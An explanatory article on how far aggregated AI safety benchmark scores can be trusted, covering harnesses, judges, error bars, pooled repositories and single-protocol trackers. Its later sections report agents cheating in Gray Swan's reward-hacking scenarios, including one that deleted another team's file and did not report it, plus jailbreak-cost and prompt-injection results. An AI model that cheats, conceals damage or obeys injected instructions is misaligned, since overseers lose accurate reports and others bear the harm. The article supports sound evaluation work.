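# How reliable are aggregated benchmark results as evidence about AI safety?

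## How a safety score travels from a test to a ranking

A safety benchmark for AI is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Most items are written requests. The model should refuse those that ask for help with something harmful, such as making a weapon, and help with those that only sound dangerous. Other benchmarks test whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat or cause damage along the way. Developers run benchmarks before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, the document that describes the model and its testing. Academic groups, companies and government institutes also run them. Other people then gather the scores into leaderboards, databases and indexes, where a buyer, journalist or official usually sees them as a list of models with the safest at the top.

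Suppose a ranking puts model A above model B. That order is evidence that A is safer only if both models faced the same items under the same conditions and someone labelled both sets of answers by the same standard. The scores must also have been copied correctly, the gap between them must be larger than chance would produce, and the items must relate to the harm that concerns the reader. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built.

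Official guidance gives readers little help in tracing a ranking back to the tests behind it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards institute NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document issued in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover refusal testing, the basis of many safety scores.

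### From test items to a number

XSTest is a good example because the path of its scores from test to ranking is public. Its 450 prompts test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Some prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, while others are similarly worded but unsafe, so a model loses points for refusing too much or too little.

The choice of test items is the first decision that shapes a safety score, and items that cover a harm badly make every later step less reliable. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. They gave every benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and used every benchmark's scorer to label all the answers. The makers of one benchmark, HarmEval, had selected its prompts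 with a filter for toxic wording. Answers to those prompts were often borderline, and HarmEval's results varied the most between scorers.

Next, the test is run by a harness, the software that gives the items to a model and computes the score. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, part of a database of test results, takes its answers from the safety leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford harness. HELM ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's message. A single harness setting can invalidate a test without anyone noticing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that made models stop at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its reasoning before it answers, so the harness recorded empty answers. Fixing this raised the score by 85.9 percentage points.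 The paper's benchmarks test knowledge of cybersecurity rather than safety, but a safety harness has the same kinds of settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller difference between two testers' results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with one tester's harness and 48.8 with the other's.

A judge then decides whether each answer counts as safe, harmful or correct. The judge may be a person, a program or another AI model, and its standard may be far stricter or looser than the reader assumes. In the original XSTest study, two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge labelled answers on a four-level scale. The AIMS database records only a 1 or 0 for each answer, so two figures that are both called XSTest may not agree.

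In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, different scorers gave very different unsafe rates for the same answers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, gave an average unsafe rate of 97%. The StrongREJECT scorer gave about 45%, and the JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, gave 12%. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety questions, recommends that anyone who publishes a judged score also report what share of unsafe answers the judge catches and what share of safe answers it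 wrongly flags.

A metric turns the labelled answers into one number. Examples are accuracy, refusal rate and attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the judge labels as getting past a model's safeguards. The same labels can yield very different numbers, depending on what the metric counts. If a model gives readable answers to only 10 of 100 items and gets 9 of those right, its accuracy is 90% when the denominator excludes the unreadable answers and 9% when it includes them. In the cybersecurity audit, problems with the denominator alone shifted scores by as much as 99.8 points.

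Berriche and colleagues write the chain up to this point as a nested function:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The innermost letter, D, is the dataset. P stands for the prompts that present the items, I for the inference procedure that gets answers from model m, E for the extraction and scoring of those answers, and A for the aggregation of the labels into one score. Changing any of the five can change both S and the order of the models, even when the models themselves stay the same. When ten models were run under a harness that standardised these choices, nine moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

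Khan and Hadfield-Menell found similar changes in rank on safety benchmarks, mostly in the middle of the list. One version of Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models in every combination of prompts and scorer, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse stayed among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions. Readers can therefore trust the top and bottom of a ranking more than the order of two neighbouring models in the middle.

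### From a number to a place in a list

Somebody then publishes the score in a paper, a system card or a web page. The result is first-party if the model's developer reports it and third-party if anyone else does. Either party may omit the settings behind the score or hold back a result that looks bad. Outsiders can seldom check one report against another. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

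Next, people or programs copy the score. For XSTest, the AIMS database holds every answer from HELM, 36,450 in all (81 models times 450 prompts), so anyone can recount the totals. Many leaderboards and system cards give only the model's name, the benchmark's name and the score. Whoever copies such a line can mistype the figure, read it from the wrong row, or attach it to the wrong version of a model. Even a perfect copy loses information, because the line is so short. For example, Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in a larger family.

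At the last stage, the operator of an index averages several scores into one, so a strong result on one test can hide a weak result on another.

These faults affect lists of models differently, depending on how each list is made. A compiled table is a leaderboard or database of scores reported by others, such as the Every Eval Ever repository, which has results for 22,235 models. Faults from every earlier stage carry over into it, and they vary by source. The operator of a single-protocol tracker runs every model itself under the same conditions, as the testing company Gray Swan does with 17 of its own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This avoids copying other people's scores and mixing results from different harnesses, but one operator's choice of items and judges affects the entire list. A composite index combines several benchmarks or indicators into one score or grade. One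 example is the Safety Index, which merges five evaluations and was launched by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The categories overlap, because Artificial Analysis runs those evaluations itself and its index therefore also has the strengths and weaknesses of a single-protocol tracker.

### Sampling error

Even if every stage goes well, a score from a limited number of items contains some chance. Other items of the same kind would have given a slightly different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the standard error, the usual measure of this variation, beneath every score. Where each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is short:

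standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. For a model that scores 90% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 84% to 96%. On the 450 prompts of XSTest, a score of 90% would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

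A ranking depends on the gap between two scores, and the error in both scores affects that gap. If model A scores 90% and model B scores 86%, each on its own sample of 100 items, the gap is 4 points with a standard error of 4.6 points, which is too uncertain to justify ranking one above the other. The error is usually smaller when both models answer the same items, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. But calculating that error requires the item-by-item results, which a table of copied totals doesn't include.

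The formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that needs a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that with fewer than a few hundred items, it usually produces error bars that are too small. For example, if a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, p is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a model that complies with 3% of such requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all 100. Error bars can also be too small when items are related, because ten rewordings of one request carry less information than ten separate requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that standard errors that allow for such clusters can be more than three times the naive ones.

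It also matters what the score is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and the formula above concerns the latter. Readers who care only about those 100 items can ignore the error from sampling items, but few readers of a safety ranking care only about those items.

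None of this accounts for the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges label 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the judges disagreed over the remaining borderline cases. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding test items does not reduce the judges' share, because a lenient judge is lenient on the new items too.

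In Messing's tests on safety and on political ideology, standard errors from the usual calculation were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. At that ratio, the 3 points in the example above would become about 6 to 10. The corrected figure also accounts for how results might vary with other judges the tester could have used. Someone comparing two models under one fixed judge would not need all of that correction, but someone comparing scores from two different leaderboards probably would.

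MLCommons warns of "substantial uncertainty" in its AILuminate benchmark because the prompts are a sample, the evaluator model makes errors, and a system's replies to the same prompt vary. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade indicates low risk compared with other available models, within the hazards tested, and does not mean that a system is free of risk.

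### Pooling results

Medicine has much longer experience of combining other people's numbers. A systematic review finds, extracts and assesses all the evidence on a question by a method fixed in advance. In the data extraction step, reviewers copy numbers and study details from reports into a dataset, much as someone compiling a table of AI scores does. In a meta-analysis, they then statistically pool the results of several studies into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise studies. Doctors and the writers of treatment guidelines act on these estimates, so a wrong number in a dataset can affect patients. Medical researchers have therefore re-extracted the data for published reviews and counted the mistakes. Reuel and colleagues applied the systematic review method to the literature on AI evaluation. They registered their plan beforehand, found 748 candidate papers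 and kept 52. Two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations, so their agreement could be measured.

There are three broad views of what to do with safety scores. One is to pool published results in a shared record, with enough detail for others to find the faults. Another is to trust only tests that one party reruns under one protocol. The most sceptical view is that most safety scores are not comparable, whoever produced them. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: how often copied numbers are wrong and whether the errors change any conclusion, whether the same metric name means the same measurement, which results never reach a leaderboard, and how much information is lost when an operator averages several scores into one.

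## The case for pooling published results in a shared record

People who want to pool published scores know that many are unreliable, but they argue that nobody can afford to rerun every test and that most discrepancies stay hidden until someone compares the results. The main advocate is the EvalEval Coalition, which has more than 500 members, according to *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Its two linked projects are Every Eval Ever, a repository of test results, and Evaluation Cards, a website for reading them. Researchers at IBM and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, work on both.

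The cost argument is strongest for agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run 9 models once on each of 9 benchmarks. One run is weak evidence because agents' results vary. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. Running every HAL test eight times would cost about $320,000.

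Agent tests are also hard to shorten. Researchers cut the computing for the HELM benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models, but the best method for agent tests cuts computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because they rarely publish detailed output that others could reuse. Hugging Face warns that if developers alone can pay for credible tests, outside checks on their models will be partial or absent.

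Cost is a weaker argument for pooling results from ordinary refusal tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 results in Every Eval Ever would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per result and leave out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. The highest estimate, which includes the fee for an AI judge, is about $1.60 per result, compared with an average of nearly $500 for HAL. At such prices, a test like XSTest, with 450 short prompts and no tools, would cost a few dollars per model. Setting up the harness and checking the judge would add staff costs, but lack of money is seldom a good reason to rely on a copied refusal score.

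The argument about discrepancies applies to cheap tests too. A leaderboard normally shows one score per model and benchmark, so readers cannot see when another tester got a different one. "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light," says Leshem Choshen, an IBM researcher and one of the project's senior leaders, in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Hugging Face researchers had to investigate at length to trace LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores to different harnesses. A shared record can name the harness next to each score.

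### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Every Eval Ever, which the coalition launched in February 2026, puts each result into a file with a standard layout. The file has five blocks of metadata, the information that a reader needs to interpret the score:

- The source: who ran the test, whether that was the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard.
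- The model: its exact name, and whether the tester used a company's online service or ran the model locally. The same model can give different answers in the two cases.
- The settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.
- The results: each score, with the range and direction of its metric. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity metric, where lower is better, and poor as a share of coding problems solved.
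- The item-by-item data, which are optional: prompts, answers and individual scores.

The optional block matters most for safety scores. When the answers are available, someone can score them with a second judge, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, and see how much the unsafe rate changes.

Few people would retype their results into a new format, so the project provides converters that turn the output of three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into the standard file. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards. A validation program then checks that the required fields are present and hold the right type of data, and warns about likely duplicates. It cannot check whether a score is true, so a mistyped number in the right format would pass.

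Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it. A contributor corrects a record by adding a new one and linking the two. The maintainers mark retracted records but leave them in place, so that anyone can repeat an earlier analysis that used them. They also keep conflicting results and don't rule on which of two sound tests is correct. If an agent's developers objected that a leaderboard had tested it with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the leaderboard's score, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one. Nobody had yet disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described this procedure, so it was untested.

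By May 2026 the repository covered 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of its results had come through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well people and programs copy numbers out of papers. It also mainly records capability tests, and has far fewer safety scores than a reader would expect from the total. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most results is a dedicated safety test, although RewardBench, which appears in two versions, includes a safety category.

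### Scores on model pages

Most people who choose a model never open a research repository. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), the company launched Community Evals on 5 February 2026. The feature displays scores on the page where people download a model and gathers them into a leaderboard for each benchmark. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the page labels it "community" until the model's owner accepts it.

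Community Evals requires far less information than Every Eval Ever. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the benchmark, the task within it and the score as required entries. The model's owner can also close a proposal or hide a result, so a developer can keep an unflattering safety score off its own model's page. To supply the missing detail, the coalition offers a converter that posts scores from Every Eval Ever to model pages with a link back to the full record. Before posting, it compares each score with those already on the page and flags any conflict. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the converter handles four benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not safety.

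The label "verified" has two meanings here. On a Hugging Face model page, it means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the Inspect AI harness. On Evaluation Cards, as EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains, it means the data came through the official account of the organisation that reported them. A developer can therefore earn that checkmark for a score that nobody else has reproduced.

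### How Evaluation Cards presents a score

Evaluation Cards combines the results in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It first matches records that belong together, since sources may write the same model's name as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It then places each score in a five-level hierarchy: family (a group of related benchmarks), composite (a published bundle of benchmarks), single benchmark, split (a subset of a benchmark's items) and metric.

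*Evaluation Cards* traces GPT-5's 0.994 on MATH from the MATH family to a composite published by Artificial Analysis, then to the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced-mathematics split and the metric, accuracy. In a safety suite, a split can be one category of harm, such as weapons, so a reader could see whether a good overall score hides a bad result in that category.

Four signals accompany the scores:

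- Reproducibility shows whether the record contains the settings needed to run the test again.
- Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields that have been filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring rules and limitations.
- Provenance shows who reported the score and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability warns the reader when reports of the same score differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

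The site doesn't turn the signals into a grade, and it leaves a cell empty where nobody has published a score.

The EvalEval Coalition promises to keep developers' results and outsiders' results side by side and never silently merge them, but the default view weakens that promise. The coalition's *Quickstart* explains that when a model has several results on a benchmark, the summary page shows their median. Readers have to switch to a more detailed view to see the range and the individual sources. Anyone who takes a number from the summary page may therefore miss the disagreement that pooling should expose.

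### What the audit of documentation found

The coalition's audit in *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the audit required only the temperature and the maximum answer length, which were missing in 93.9% and 95.6% of cases. Agent tests also had to state the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and none stated the plan or the limits. The audit did not check for random seeds or hardware, so even a result that passed might be impossible to repeat exactly.

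Developers documented their results less thoroughly than third parties did. In the 180 model-benchmark pairs where both had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these gaps may have arisen during transfer. Leaderboards often export little beyond the scores, so a setting that the original tester published may never reach the repository. The coalition's *Quickstart* treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", which is too strong if the converter's source data didn't include that detail. The audit measures what is in the pooled record, and a reader who needs a missing setting may still find it in the original paper.

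Benchmarks look just as thinly documented, with the median benchmark 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. That figure partly reflects how many benchmarks the coalition's own software had covered. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a benchmark card, the automatically generated summary from which the site takes details such as goals and intended uses. For the rest, those fields were presumably empty even if the benchmark's creators had published the information.

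The live site, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, has since grown to 134,652 combinations, and the share with a gap in their settings has fallen to 78%. Yet this doesn't show that testers have begun to disclose more, because the coalition has changed the definition. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight items:

| Item | Tests to which it applies |
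|---|---|
| Harness, harness version, test set | All |
| Decoding (how the model picks its words), output length | All except those scored from the model's word probabilities |
| Reasoning budget | Those that involve reasoning |
| Context handling, number of attempts | Those that involve agents |

The new list is longer, but each item is easier to satisfy. A record needs only one of several fields to pass an item, so a record that omits the temperature can pass on decoding if it gives another randomness setting. The site skips the items for agents if nothing in a record indicates that the test involved one, so a tester who leaves out that fact faces fewer checks. The completeness figure on the site's front page is also not comparable with the 10.7%, because it is an average over scores rather than a median over benchmarks.

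### Rerunning part of HELM

Batzner and colleagues tested whether a shared format helps find faults. They ran three open models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with those HELM had published. All the benchmarks consist of single questions and answers.

After converting both sets of results to the Every Eval Ever format, they matched the items by content, using a hash of each prompt and its first correct answer. A hash is a code computed from text, and it changes if even one character differs. They measured agreement as the share of matched scores that were equal to within a billionth. This is much stricter than comparing totals, since two runs can reach the same total while getting different questions right.

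The items matched in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs, and IBM Research describes the overall agreement as good. All three mismatches came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the texts matched, so anyone matching items by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions. An update to pandas, a software library for handling data, had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed selected different products. The team confirmed this by running HELM with the old and new versions of pandas.

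The largest disagreement among the matched items concerned Pythia on a test of reasoning in everyday language. HELM's published record showed empty answers and scores of zero. Pythia had answered, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so it discarded the text. The new run produced readable answers and scores that were low but above zero. Berriche and colleagues found almost the same fault in their cybersecurity audit. The fault could do more damage on a refusal test, because a judge might count an empty answer as a safe one.

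On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, agreement was about 92% for all three models. Here the likely cause was chance. The benchmark's settings make the model choose its words partly at random, so its answers change between runs. If p is the probability that the model gets an item right on any one run, the probability that two runs agree on that item is

p² + (1 − p)²

The first term covers the case where both runs are right, and the second covers the case where both are wrong. The runs agree half the time if p is 0.5 and 92% of the time if p is 0.04. When some items are easier than others, agreement is higher than the formula gives for the average p. HELM had stored one answer per question and the new run stored five, so the comparison was not perfectly even, but the observed figures fit this explanation. Two runs can therefore disagree on 8% of items without either tester having made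 a mistake.

Several smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia. The team could not tell whether they came from the model file, the numerical precision or the software that ran the model.

The study supports pooling, but its conditions were favourable. Anyone can download these three models, and HELM publishes item-by-item results, which few other sources do. Tests of agents, or of closed models that a company may update, would be harder to match. The shared format exposed the mismatches, but to explain them the team had to rerun the tests and search HELM's original logs.

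### Information that nobody recorded

A standard layout can show that a setting is missing, but it cannot supply the missing information. If a developer never states which system prompt it used in a refusal test, its score can't be compared with anyone else's, even if the database has a field for the prompt. A large collection of such scores may look more trustworthy than the scattered pages they came from. The coalition warns researchers in *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* that many poorly documented results can look like good coverage.

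Batzner and colleagues accept that developers and leaderboard operators may keep omitting important settings, and that the format can reveal a discrepancy without identifying its cause. They still chose to admit incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded many existing results, and they argue that an explicit gap is more useful than a hidden one. If someone submits a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the repository accepts it with a warning, and an analyst who needs to know the harness can filter it out.

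Filtering works only if enough results remain. In the *Evaluation Cards* audit, an analyst who kept only the combinations with every required setting would have had 1,763 of 50,461 left. Someone comparing two particular models on a safety test might have found no results left for one or both.

The coalition hopes that visible gaps will eventually embarrass testers into filling them. "Once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift," Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, told IBM Research. That may prove right, but it is still a prediction. The simplest test would be to apply one fixed definition of reproducibility to each year's published results.

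## The case for trusting only tests rerun by one party under one protocol

An undisclosed setting distorts a comparison less when one operator has used it for every model. People who take this view would set aside most compiled tables and rely on single-protocol trackers, which don't copy scores from other reports and use the same definition of "attack success rate" for every model.

A good argument for this view is that nearly all model-benchmark pairs in the pooled record have results from only one party. A gap between two models' scores may therefore come from differences in how their testers ran the benchmark. In a tracker where one party runs every test under one protocol, only the model changes from one row to the next.

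Using one judge throughout also limits the damage from that judge's mistakes. Let T be the score a perfect judge would give a model, b an error the actual judge makes for all models alike, and e an error it makes for one model in particular. The gap between models A and B is then

(T_A + b + e_A) − (T_B + b + e_B) = (T_A − T_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The shared error b cancels when models are compared. A judge that is 10 points too strict lowers every score by 10 points and does not change the ranking. Model-specific errors remain, and identical settings can cause them. For example, HELM applied the same line-break rule to every model, but the rule erased Pythia's answers.

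### Filling gaps in the published results

Pooling cannot supply a result that nobody has produced, and in 2024 most safety results were missing. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks, counting reports from either a model's developer or a benchmark's creators.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Models with a full result | Models with a result for an earlier version only |
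|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 4 | 2 |
| HarmBench | Resistance to attacks on safeguards | 321 | 3 | 3 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 450 | 5 | 2 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Harmful answers to hostile users | 38,961 | 3 | 0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refusal of plainly harmful requests | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Before Kaiyom and colleagues ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks, full results existed for 17 of the 120 combinations. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, had no results on any of the benchmarks, so a buyer could not have compared GPT-4o with Claude 3 Opus on these tests, even by pooling all the published results. The three models with results on AnthropicRedTeam were all Anthropic's.

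The leaderboard has since grown to cover 81 models on XSTest, and its results are now also included in the kind of shared database that supporters of pooling want. However, its original scope looks dated. Its six risk categories were violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, while newer trackers focus on weapons and the behaviour of agents.

Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China for models from 15 developers, makes a similar case in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It argues that developers' self-assessments lack a common standard and that one-off tests by outsiders can't track changes over time.

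### Measuring how often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. Gray Swan has reports on 78 models, but coverage is uneven. It has results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models and on cheating for 20. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 evaluation results, and the one on Gemini 4 Neon contains 8.

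*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, called Reward Hacking, which puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Each model gets at least 125 runs, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run. The repeats help less if the scenarios are unrepresentative, because repeating a scenario gives no information about how the agent would behave in a different one.

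The tracker defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Because the agent freed up the space, someone who thinks of cheating as fooling the scorer might not call this cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, but this case is less clear.

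| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom of this list are far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

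The ranking also depends on the hazard, so a single protocol can establish which model did better on one test but doesn't produce a general safety ranking. Google's models did best on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Two Gemini 4 models had break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of failing within 15 attacks. These figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the launch.

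A low rate on one operator's scenarios doesn't carry over to another's either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of Gray Swan's list, on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to cheat and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. The models were older and the tasks were different, so these results don't contradict Gray Swan's. But they suggest that Gray Swan's percentages describe its 25 scenarios better than they describe agents at work in general.

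### Measuring what an attack costs

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures safeguards by what it would cost to defeat them. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The four models in the first edition were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

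*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, and 1,500 attacks that combine known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A program chose 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester specified the other 500. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This threshold excludes one-off successes and identifies the reusable methods a malicious user would want.

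Trying every attack on every request with four models would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million tests. FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages to save money:

- All the attacks faced 8 requests per domain, and those that worked on at least half went on.
- The survivors faced 24 new requests per domain, with the same pass mark.
- The remaining attacks faced the full 72, with the pass mark of 75%.

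The first stage needed 240,000 tests. Attacks advanced separately for each model and domain, so success in one domain could not make up for failure in another.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the hand-specified attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

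For the other two models, FAR.AI could calculate only a lower bound of about $14,000. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of working attacks runs from zero to about 0.4%. FAR.AI's bound comes from the top of such an interval. A longer search without success would have narrowed the interval and raised the bound, so the more than hundredfold gap partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The two-tier pattern is much more reliable than the dollar figures, and Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating cost changed the amounts but not the order.

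FAR.AI also published the error rates of its judge, which few operators do. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, counted an attack as a success only if the answer complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the expected harmful content. FAR.AI's own testers labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 89%. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

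Because the judge missed some successes, an effective attack can score below the 75% pass mark. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76% and barely pass. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, it would score 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the hand-specified attacks included 10 universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The same attacks yielded none in biology for Grok 4.5, but that is weak evidence of a complete fix when the judge misses a third of real successes.

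FAR.AI replies that it may have undercounted jailbreaks, but that the misses don't affect the comparison between models. This is plausible for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which had similar miss rates of 24.7% and 23.0%. It is harder to confirm for the strongest models. The hand-labelled sample contained earlier Claude and GPT models, and attacks on those rarely succeeded, so there were few successes for the judge to miss.

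The test conditions also differed slightly. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with a medium amount of reasoning, while the other two models ran with a high amount. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to break, so this difference should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, yet they had the best results. The limits on answer length differed too, but FAR.AI saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the tightest limit.

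The launch statement contains a mistake that no protocol would have prevented. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of finding an attack that works in at least one domain. A journalist who relied on the statement would have greatly overstated the result, even though the same organisation ran the test, calculated the figure and wrote the statement.

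### Agreement between independent trackers

If two operators with different test items and judges rank the same models in the same order, the order probably doesn't depend on either operator's choices. Chemical and biological misuse is the natural area to check, because both FAR.AI and Gray Swan cover it. However, FAR.AI's edition dates from July, and the newest results on Gray Swan's tracker are for models released in November. So readers can use the newest reports to compare developers but not identical models, and only for OpenAI and Google.

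| Test | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks, all domains | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 |
| Gray Swan, chemical misuse, chance of a break in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 2.3% | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% |
| Gray Swan, biological misuse, chance of a break in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.9%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 3.3% | Gemini 4 Neon: 6.2% |

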